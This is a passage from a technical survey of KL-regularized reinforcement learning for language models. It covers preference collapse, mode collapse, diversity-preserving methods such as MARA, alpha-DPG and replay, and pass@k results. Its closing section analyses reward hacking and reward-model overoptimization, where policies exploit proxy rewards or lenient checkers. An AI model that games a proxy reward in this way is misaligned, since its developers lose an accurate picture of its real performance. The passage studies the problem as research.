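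where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives a two-outcome result of this kind and concludes that RLHF greatly over-represents the majority. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer, 49% prefer the other, and the reference model gives both equally often. With β = 0.01, the target gives the slightly more popular answer 98% of the time.

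In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores the minority's preference. They attribute it to the KL penalty, which carries the reference model's bias into the target. In the next table, the reference model gives answer B 10% of the time, but 60% of people prefer B to A.

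| β | Probability of B in the target |
|---|---|
| infinite (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.16 | about 60% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.01 | more than 99.99% |

A strong penalty reproduces the reference model's bias, and a weak one makes the target policy almost always choose the response that a modest majority prefers. One value of β happens to match the 60% preference, but a prompt with a different reference probability or majority would need another value.

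The bias would remain even with a perfect reward model, so better preference data cannot remove it. Xiao, Li and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't eliminate it. Early stopping can't fully remove it either, because the training target is still biased.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward). Under the assumed preference model, that probability is the share of people who would choose the answer. An entropy bonus does not favour fluent text, so they condition the method on responses that resemble natural language. For Llama-2-7B, the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 with this method and 2.23 with standard RLHF. For OPT-1.3B, the figures were 0.68 and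 1.16.

Matching people's preferences is useful when the proportions carry information. Xiao, Li and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90% preference would lead to a different menu than a 20% preference. A user who wants a single recommendation may be better served by the majority's choice.

Raters may also like text simply because it sounds familiar. The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* calls this typicality bias and connects it to mode collapse. To see its effect, suppose the reward is an output's quality plus α log π_ref(y), where α measures how much raters like typical text. The tilted distribution is then proportional to

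π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

The power is above 1, so this is the same kind of sharpening as in the earlier calibration example.

Suppose four equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities and renormalizing gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The chance that two requests return the same joke rises from 30% to 49%, although the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.18 nats. With β = 0.01, the power is 11, and the most familiar joke appears 96% of the time.

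The bias can be much stronger for long texts, whose log probabilities vary more. If one essay's log probability is 10 nats higher than another's, raising both probabilities to the power of 3 increases the gap to 30 nats. A reward based only on the final answer to a mathematics problem avoids this cause of narrowing because the familiarity of the wording does not affect the score.

### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

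If the reward and the reference model together determine a narrow target, changing the reward can widen it. The log-odds formula shows how large the change must be. Two outputs are equally probable in the target when the rarer one's extra reward equals β times the difference in reference log probability. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this condition into an algorithm, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA):

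1. Sample a batch of outputs from the policy and score them.
2. Call an output good if its reward is at least a threshold τ.
3. Choose as the anchor, z, the good output with the highest reference probability.
4. Replace the reward of each good output y with r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.
5. Update the policy as usual.

For rewards with a known range, τ can be a constant. Otherwise it can be a high percentile of the rewards in the batch.

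In the earlier five-output example, the correct outputs have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and β is 0.455. The second is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The first output's reward becomes 1 + 0.455 log(0.22/0.10) = 1.36, and the third's becomes 1.09. All three have the same weight in the target, 0.22 × 9 = 1.98, while the two wrong outputs each keep their weight of 0.25. After renormalization, each correct output has a probability of 0.31 and each wrong one has 0.04. The ordinary tilt gave the correct outputs probabilities of 0.18, 0.40 and 0.32.

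By design, MARA discards the reference model's odds among good outputs, even though those odds reflect fluency as well as habit. Its ideal target gives every acceptable string equal probability, so a method that can be worded in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the share of a method with one wording. If a checker accepts a correct answer followed by nonsense, MARA gives that answer a bonus for being improbable under the reference model. The checker or reward model must therefore be strict enough to exclude such outputs.

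GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer if it was in the right format. With ordinary training at several values of β, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers almost equally often.

This experiment shows that MARA can help, but it does not show that the target caused the collapse. The two answers had equal rewards, so an exact tilt would have kept the original model's odds between them.

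They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real chatbot users, using scores from a reward model. RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm, was the starting point for MARA. The table gives results on separate test prompts, with rewards from a different reward model. The last column estimates how many distinct ideas the model gave in ten answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct ideas |
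|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA earned higher rewards and produced more varied wording than the other methods. The evidence that it produced more varied ideas is weaker, because the standard errors in the last column are about 0.25. Every method produced less variety of meaning than the untrained model. Ordinary training barely changed the number of distinct ideas, so there was little lost diversity of ideas to restore.

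One test of MARA used a drug-discovery model that writes chemical formulas. The reward combined predicted binding to a target protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and each run could score up to 10,000 molecules. At a reward threshold of 0.80, MARA found 6,834 distinct good molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm, REINVENT. On a task that allowed only one kind of chemical reaction, MARA found 5,635 and REINVENT found 5,433. Broader measures of structural variety were about the same for the two algorithms.

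These gains depended on REINVENT's sigma parameter, which was 128 in those comparisons. With sigma at 256, REINVENT found more good molecules than MARA in three of four comparisons.

### Does a stronger penalty restore diversity?

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. The log-odds formula predicts that a stronger KL penalty (a larger β) will reduce this loss when good outputs have different rewards, because it shrinks the effect of each difference. With 0/1 rewards, all correct answers have the same reward, so β should not affect the variety among them.

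d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, provide a good test of the second prediction. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning under constraints on ingredients. A program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it used. Their measure of diversity is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, this measure doesn't rise merely because a model is right more often.

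They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. Averaged over the three kinds of problem where they could measure the original model's diversity, a larger β preserved more diversity but lowered the chance of a correct answer within eight attempts.

In the ingredients task, the original model's diversity was 0.91, and an exact tilt would have kept it at about that level for every β. Training with a strong penalty (β = 0.3) left diversity at 0.93, close to the target's. Training without a penalty reduced it to zero, so the collapse came from training rather than from the target.

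A strong penalty limits the success rate much more when the reference model is weak. By the earlier formula for 0/1 rewards, β = 0.3 raises a success rate of 50% to 97%, but a rate of 1% only to 22%. d'Aliberti and colleagues found a similar contrast with β = 0.3, where the model solved 83% of the ingredients problems within eight attempts but only 21% of the algebra problems. Even an untrained model with 14 times as many parameters solved only 23% of the algebra problems, compared with 88% of the ingredients problems.

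For comparison, they replaced the penalty with replay, which saves one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. On the algebra problems, this raised the success rate to 82%, but diversity was 0.04, lower than the 0.10 with the strong penalty. Replay can preserve solutions that the original model rarely gave, if training finds them at least once.

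*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Diversity kept falling during training without a penalty. Adding a penalty preserved some diversity when the base model was reasonably capable, but lowered accuracy on the training problems. The paper suggests this explains why studies disagree about the value of the penalty.

A penalty strong enough for one task may be too weak for another. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, values of β up to 0.03 did not reliably prevent collapse, although the algebra predicts that the odds stay the same at each of these values.

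### Strategy collapse

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study a more damaging failure, in which a model's accuracy rises during training and then suddenly drops. They attribute the drop to the loss of different strategies for solving a problem. They define a strategy as a group of outputs that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods.

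The drop occurred with GRPO, two of its variants, and versions of GRPO with an added penalty on either KL or the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. On problems from the 2026 AIME, all these methods eventually collapsed in both model families tested, Qwen and Phi.

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the penalties fail. They treat each strategy as a single choice with a fixed reward. If the gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. For KL, this follows from the log-odds formula. With four strategies that start out equally common, a reward gap of 5.7β is enough to give the best one 99% of the probability. If β is 0.04, that gap is only 0.23.

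However, an exact tilt of whole outputs need not narrow the policy this much. In the earlier example of two solution methods, A succeeds 10% of the time and B 60%. If each method's reward is its success rate, the gap is 0.5. With β = 0.04, a tilt over methods would multiply the odds of B by about 270,000 and nearly eliminate A. A tilt over outputs multiplies those odds by at most six, because B succeeds six times as often, so A keeps the 20% share it has in the filtered model. The results differ because a tilt over outputs can discard A's failed attempts and keep its successful ones, whereas under the theorem the policy can only use A less often.

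The theorem shows how a penalty could fail if training favours whole methods, but it doesn't show that the KL-regularized target requires the collapse. The experiments are stronger evidence that a penalty may not be enough in practice. However, their main comparison has only one result for each penalty, so it can't show whether a larger β would have worked.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another language model to generate four methods for each training problem, and the policy attempts the problem with each one. A regularizer then compares how much the log probability of correct answers has increased for each method since training began, and pushes these increases closer together. The regularizer is zero if every correct answer has gained the same amount of log probability, as in the tilted distribution with 0/1 rewards. It therefore enforces a property that the usual target already has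 but that training failed to preserve.

| Method, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on AIME 2026 | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| GRPO with JS penalty | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO with suggested methods only | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The suggestions alone brought no improvement over GRPO, so the gain depended on adding the regularizer.

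## Why do trained models narrow further than the target requires?

A trained model can end up narrower than the tilted distribution for two reasons. First, the network may be unable to represent the target, and a weak penalty then favours policies that give a few correct answers very reliably. Second, ordinary gradient training reinforces common correct answers more than rare ones, so the model can lose the rare ones even when the network could represent the target.

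### When the network cannot represent the target

The second projection, onto the model class, selects the reachable policy with the lowest KL(π‖p_λ). Dymetman examines what happens to this policy as β shrinks. By the identity for the training objective, a policy π′ beats a policy π when

success rate of π′ − success rate of π > β [KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)]

The right-hand side goes to zero as β does, so a given gain in correctness outweighs a given finite increase in distance from the reference model once β is small enough.

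In the earlier five-output example, suppose a network can represent only two policies. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the filtered model's proportions among correct answers. The second is right 98% of the time but gives output 3 in 88% of cases. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.44 nats for the first policy and 1.22 nats for the second. The second therefore scores higher on the KL-regularized objective whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. An unrestricted search would select neither policy, because the tilted distribution scores higher than both.

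Highly concentrated policies are also easy for a language model to represent. A network can memorize one correct answer just by making the right token probable at each step. Matching the filtered model is much harder, because it requires the token-by-token forecasts of success described earlier. Dymetman therefore expects a weak penalty to push training toward a few correct answers, but offers this as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

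A toy experiment by Dymetman illustrates the prediction. The outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens drawn from 0, 1 and 2, and a sequence is correct if its last token equals its first. The reference model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first token when it picks the third. There were few enough sequences to calculate the objective and its gradient exactly, without sampling.

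| λ = 1/β | Entropy, nats | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The reference model has an entropy of about 3.1 nats and the filtered model about 2.0. The trained policy's entropy falls to 0.04 nats, although the target has nine correct sequences. Eight other random reference models showed the same pattern.

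Some bigram policies stay much closer to the filtered model. The one that minimizes KL(p*‖π) has a divergence of 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But it is right only 39% of the time, so a developer who wants accuracy would not choose it. Bigram policies have to trade accuracy against coverage, while the ideal target does not.

That trade-off explains only part of the collapse. In a bigram policy that is always correct, each middle token can go with only one first token, so the policy can produce at most three different sequences. It can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions. The published figures imply that the best policy of this kind is about 1.7 nats from the reference model, while a policy that always writes 000 is about 2.2 nats away. Both have perfect accuracy, so the objective is higher for the three-sequence policy at every positive β. The limits of the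 model class account for the fall from nine correct sequences to three, and the optimizer accounts for the fall from three to one. At β = 0.01 the objective differs by only 0.004 between the two policies, which does little to drive gradient ascent back toward the lost sequences.

The toy example also exaggerates the mismatch. Its reference model uses both earlier tokens, so the bigram class cannot represent even that model, whereas a language model starts fine-tuning as an exact copy of its reference model.

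### Collapse when the network can represent the target

Dymetman repeated the experiment with a policy that could use both earlier tokens and so could match the target. When λ was large, the policy still collapsed under exact gradient ascent from the reference model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depended on the training path as well as the objective.

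The simple softmax model used earlier, in which each output i has its own score z_i, shows how this can happen. With a 0/1 reward and no penalty, the objective is P, the total probability of a correct answer. Its slope with respect to z_i is π_i(1 − P) for a correct output and −π_i P for a wrong one. The log odds between two correct outputs a and b equal z_a − z_b, so under plain gradient ascent

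rate of change of log(π_a/π_b) = (π_a − π_b)(1 − P)

When two outputs earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common becomes even more common, because the policy samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often.

With very small steps, e^(−z) falls at the same rate for every correct output, so it reaches zero first for the one that started with the highest score. The next table shows how that output comes to dominate in the five-output example.

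| Success rate | Output 1's share of correct answers | Output 2's share | Output 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| 99% | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 94% | 5% |

An exact tilt would keep the shares in the first row at every success rate. Gradient ascent changes them only moderately before it reaches 90% success, and most of the change happens while it removes the last few errors. Stopping early would therefore preserve much of the variety in this example.

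Natural gradient removes the factor π_i from the update, so the odds between correct outputs stay fixed. The rewards and the starting policy are the same with or without natural gradient, so the optimizer alone determines whether the policy collapses.

With a KL penalty and a separate score for each output, the tilted distribution is the only full-support policy with zero gradient, so a collapsed policy is not permanent. But the gradient on an output's score is proportional to its probability. Suppose β is 0.01 and training has cut a correct answer from 10% to 0.01%. Its score then rises by only about 0.000007 per step of size 1, so recovery could take longer than any realistic training run.

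Sampling makes recovery harder, because most groups contain no example of a rare answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to a solution's score also goes to zero as the solution's probability does. Their replay method avoids this by training on stored solutions whether or not the policy still produces them.

### Is the objective or the optimizer to blame?

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) generalize the formula to any rewards. The log odds between outcomes a and b change at the rate π_a A_a − π_b A_b, where A is an outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. They conclude that maximizing average reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularization or optimizer.

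Their theorem is narrower than that because it assumes plain gradient ascent on softmax scores. Natural gradient is a counterexample to the broader claim when rewards are equal, and adding an entropy or KL term changes the objective and its optimum. d'Aliberti and colleagues use the same kind of model but draw a more accurate conclusion for 0/1 rewards. All policies that are always correct earn the same expected reward, so the concentration comes from the training dynamics. When rewards differ and there is no penalty, Sinha and colleagues are right that the objective itself favours the outcome with the highest reward.

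One of their experiments shows the feedback loop. A policy moved across a grid toward either of two destinations with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. With GRPO and an entropy bonus, the policy reached both destinations early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 routes almost every time. Dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same destination kept the policy going to both.

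Sinha and colleagues also tested this correction on Gemma-3 4B, using problems with a complete list of valid answers. The figures are the percentage of those answers that appeared in the trained model's samples.

| Problem | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

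Both versions had a KL penalty, so the penalty was not enough to prevent the narrowing. The correction changes the target as well as the dynamics. In the simple model without a penalty, it makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. MARA, the reward adjustment described earlier, has a similar effect on good outputs.

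The formulas give every outcome an independent score, but a language model shares its weights across outputs, so they don't describe it literally. A long answer may have a probability of 10⁻³¹, and differences between probabilities that small would have no visible effect on training. The feedback loop is more plausible for choices that many answers share, such as an opening phrase or a solution method.

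### Measuring solution mode collapse

D'Aliberti and colleagues used ModeBench to test this idea on whole solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for only 22.

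They then checked whether more computation would restore the lost solutions in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table averages their diversity measure over the five problem types.

| Training | Diversity | Success within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, 8 passes through the data | 0.004 | 44.4% |
| Dr. GRPO, 12 passes | 0.013 | 43.4% |
| Dr. GRPO, 24 samples per group instead of 16 | 0.008 | 43.5% |
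| Dr. GRPO with replay, 8 passes | 0.376 | 74.8% |

Raising the sampling temperature did not help much either. At a temperature of 2, diversity was still at most 0.021 on the four kinds of problem where it could be measured. Because of the collapse, nearly every group of answers to the Python problems was either all correct or all wrong, so only 1.5% of updates on those problems contained any reward signal.

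Replaying only the first correct solution found for each problem raised diversity to 0.218, so replay does more than balance several known solutions. Keeping one correct solution in training seems to make the policy more likely to use other correct solutions, although the simple model does not predict this.

The same study found little variety in much larger models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 correct answers to 128 graph-colouring problems, and 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring. If the model had used the available colourings equally often, the figure would have been about 19%. Repeated sampling also recovered few of the possible solutions. On a set of Python problems that had about 355 solutions each on average, 512 attempts per problem produced an average of 1.3 of them.

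These figures do not show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because they don't include the same models before that stage. The results also depend on the prompt's wording and on what counts as a distinct solution. When the researchers removed guidance about the order of operations from the algebra prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 0.9 more distinct solutions per eight correct answers. In some of the Python comparisons, most of replay's advantage disappeared when they counted the two members of a factor pair as one solution.

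### Success within k attempts

Much of the evidence on narrowing comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and researchers average this over many problems. With a 0/1 reward, an exact tilt raises every success rate strictly between 0 and 1, so it cannot lower pass@k on the training prompts for any k.

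For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the success rate, not on the variety of correct answers. A drop at large k means the model has almost stopped solving some problems, which can happen when it loses a solution method. Suppose a model uses methods A and B equally often, and B always solves 90% of the problems while A always solves only the other 10%. The model succeeds on half its first attempts and solves 99.6% of problems within eight attempts. If training makes it use only B, first-attempt success rises to 90%, but the model never solves the remaining 10%, however many attempts it gets.

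Yue and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this pattern by comparing reasoning models with their base models. Dymetman lists their work among the studies in which success over many attempts fell, sometimes below the base model's level. Lee and colleagues cite it for the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning the base model already had, while training on a stronger model's answers can add new reasoning.

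One objection is that a large k rewards lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. A base model that guesses widely could therefore score higher than a model that reasons better.

Formal proofs largely avoid this objection because a program checks every step. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and tested it on 200 theorems with 256 attempts each. GRPO without a penalty did much better than the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model overtook it by the sixteenth and had proved 11 more theorems after all 256.

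Their breakdown by difficulty matches the two-method example. GRPO raised the success rate on many theorems of medium difficulty to at least 80%. But the trained model failed in all 256 attempts at some other theorems that the starting model could sometimes prove. On one theorem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

The drop is not universal. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged results over three sets of mathematics problems.

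| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) | 26.5% | 72.7% |

The changes in pass@256 are small compared with the variation between random seeds. This experiment gives no sign that the model trained with a penalty lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before. Without a penalty, the direction of the change was at least consistent, since pass@256 also fell with two other algorithms, BNPO and DAPO, which ended at 69.9% and 69.6%.

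### Training directly toward the filtered model

Because KL(π‖p*) is infinite for ordinary networks, training toward the filtered model p* needs another measure. Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergence, which for α between 0 and 1 is

D_α(π, p*) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α p*(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

It stays finite even when the policy produces wrong answers. As α approaches 0, it becomes KL(p*‖π), which strongly penalizes the loss of correct answers. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(π‖p*), which strongly penalizes wrong answers.

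The sum in the formula separates accuracy from coverage. If the policy has success rate P and distribution q over correct answers, the sum equals P^α × Σ q(y)^α p*(y)^(1−α). The first factor rewards accuracy, and the second rewards keeping the filtered model's proportions.

Two policies illustrate the trade-off. One always gives the same correct answer, which has a probability of 1% under the filtered model. The other keeps all the filtered model's proportions but sometimes answers wrongly. To match the first, the second must be right 99.5% of the time at α = 0.999, but only 60% at α = 0.9 and 1% at α = 0.5.

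Their algorithm, α-DPG, samples answers from the current policy. Before subtracting the average for the prompt, it gives each one the score

[p*(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) − 1

A correct answer scores higher if the policy gives it less often than the filtered model would, which counteracts the winner-take-all effect. Wrong answers score −1. When α is close to 1, all correct answers score almost the same, and the method behaves like a policy gradient without a penalty. Calculating p* requires the reference model's success rate, which the researchers estimated from just four samples per problem. They also capped scores at 10 because training was otherwise unstable for small values of α.

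| Training on Lean proofs | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for improbable proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.95 | 68.6% | 84.5% |

Raising α makes the first attempt more accurate but lowers the number of theorems the model can prove with many attempts. That number is highest at α = 0.25, where it is only four more than the starting model's. The bonus for improbable proofs does about as well as α = 0.9, which means much of the benefit is available without changing the divergence.

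Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to the usual direction of KL combined with a network that cannot match the target. Their experiment does not isolate that cause, because the GRPO run that lost coverage had no KL term and the one with a strong penalty kept its coverage. They acknowledge that a different divergence could help by changing either the best policy the network can reach or the path training takes, and they suggest raising α gradually during training to distinguish these two effects.

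The run with β = 0.1 also ended far from the ideal target. An exact tilt at that strength would raise a success rate of 1% to 99.6%, but the model succeeded on only 61% of its attempts at new theorems. Either training stopped well short of the optimum, or much of what the model gained on the training theorems did not carry over to new ones.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also match a distribution, but only within each group of sampled answers. Their method, DMPO, gives each answer a target share that rises exponentially with its reward. It adds a term to the GRPO loss for the squared difference between these target shares and the policy's shares. It computes the policy's shares from each answer's average log probability per token.

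DMPO's target differs from the filtered model. It does not depend on the reference model's probabilities, so equally rewarded answers get equal shares. It also gives wrong answers a positive share. DMPO cannot restore a solution that no longer appears in any group. Li and colleagues present the added term as an approximation to forward KL, but the term is a squared error, which treats the two distributions symmetrically and so does not favor covering one over the other.

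Optimization problems such as finding short routes have many valid solutions, but few are close to the best. On such problems, training with DMPO instead of GRPO raised a score that reflects solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% for text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% for problems with images. The gains suggest that the model searched more effectively, but they are only indirect evidence about diversity, because a model could score higher by giving one better solution every time.

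## Does staying close in KL prevent reward hacking?

Staying close in KL limits the damage from reward hacking but does not prevent it. An exact projection makes the smallest change to the reference model that reaches a given average proxy reward, whatever that change does to the true reward. If the reference model occasionally produces an output that the proxy greatly overrates, the smallest change may be to produce that output more often.

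### True reward on a proxy slice

Distributions with the same average proxy reward can differ widely in average true reward, and the one closest to the reference model does not necessarily have the highest. The tilt raises the average true reward only if true reward is positively correlated with exp(λ × proxy reward) among the reference model's outputs, by the covariance formula given earlier.

Suppose the checker in the five-output example accepts output 3 by mistake. The reference model then passes the check 50% of the time but is right 32% of the time. The tilt with λ = ln 9 raises the pass rate to 90% and the true success rate to 57.6%. The share of passing outputs that are right stays at 64%, because the tilt preserves the proportions among outputs with the same reward.

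With a 0/1 proxy, the true success rate on a single prompt changes linearly with the pass rate, so it cannot rise and then fall as the pass rate increases. That would require a proxy with at least three levels or a policy that departs from the tilt. Real training can depart from the tilt because ordinary gradient steps favour the most common accepted output, which the checker may have accepted by mistake.

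### The square-root limit

A KL limit also restricts how much reward a policy can gain. In the Donsker-Varadhan inequality from earlier, let g be t × (reward − its reference average), for any positive t. Suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, which means that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The logarithm in the inequality is then at most t²σ²/2, so

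t × gain in average reward ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the tightest limit leads to

gain in average reward ≤ σ √(2 KL(π‖π_ref))

This limit allows a gain of one standard deviation at 0.5 nats, two at 2 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no better algorithm can exceed it. The exact tilt reaches the limit when rewards are normally distributed. For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

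If the true reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, the same inequality applies to it, so its average cannot rise or fall by more than σ√(2 KL). A small KL divergence therefore guarantees limited harm, but at the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, the bound allows a fall of up to 4.5 standard deviations.

Mroueh also derives an upper bound on the tilted policy's true gain. The bound is the proxy gain minus a term for how much the proxy overrates the outputs of a second policy, which is tilted toward the true reward. If this overrating grows in proportion to the second policy's KL divergence from the reference model, the bound can rise and then fall, as measured curves do. Because this growth is an assumption, the result does not explain why reward models err in this way.

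### True reward measured against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured these curves. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They optimized against the proxies by best-of-n sampling, which approximates the tilt, or by PPO without a KL penalty.

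With both methods, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell while the proxy reward continued to rise. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref) and constants a and b fitted to each proxy, the curves were

best-of-n: true gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d (a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the reference model, where its slope becomes infinite.

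True reward peaked higher when the proxy was larger or was trained on more comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much farther from the initial policy in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward.

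Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty increased the proxy reward, as one would expect if it kept the policy nearer to the projection, but it did not measurably improve the true reward. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two rewards. Its effect on the true reward was like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

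Later experiments found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not remove the decline.

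Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, also saw the true reward fall when they trained a policy against standard reward models. They designed their own reward model to discard information that is irrelevant to people's preferences. When GPT-4 compared answers to requests for help, the policy trained with this model won 54.5% of comparisons and lost 12.0% against ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty. Against RLHF with the penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%, so the penalty seems to have helped somewhat. This is compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues, because a penalty can improve the final model by keeping it nearer to the peak in true reward without raising that peak.

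### How the KL limit should depend on the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best KL limit depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192.

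This peak rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the peak's variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, while M and √M fitted much worse. More data therefore raises the peak only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an approximate tilt.

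Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p might suit a given prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of these, so

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of KL(π‖π_ref) and log(1 + 2pM))

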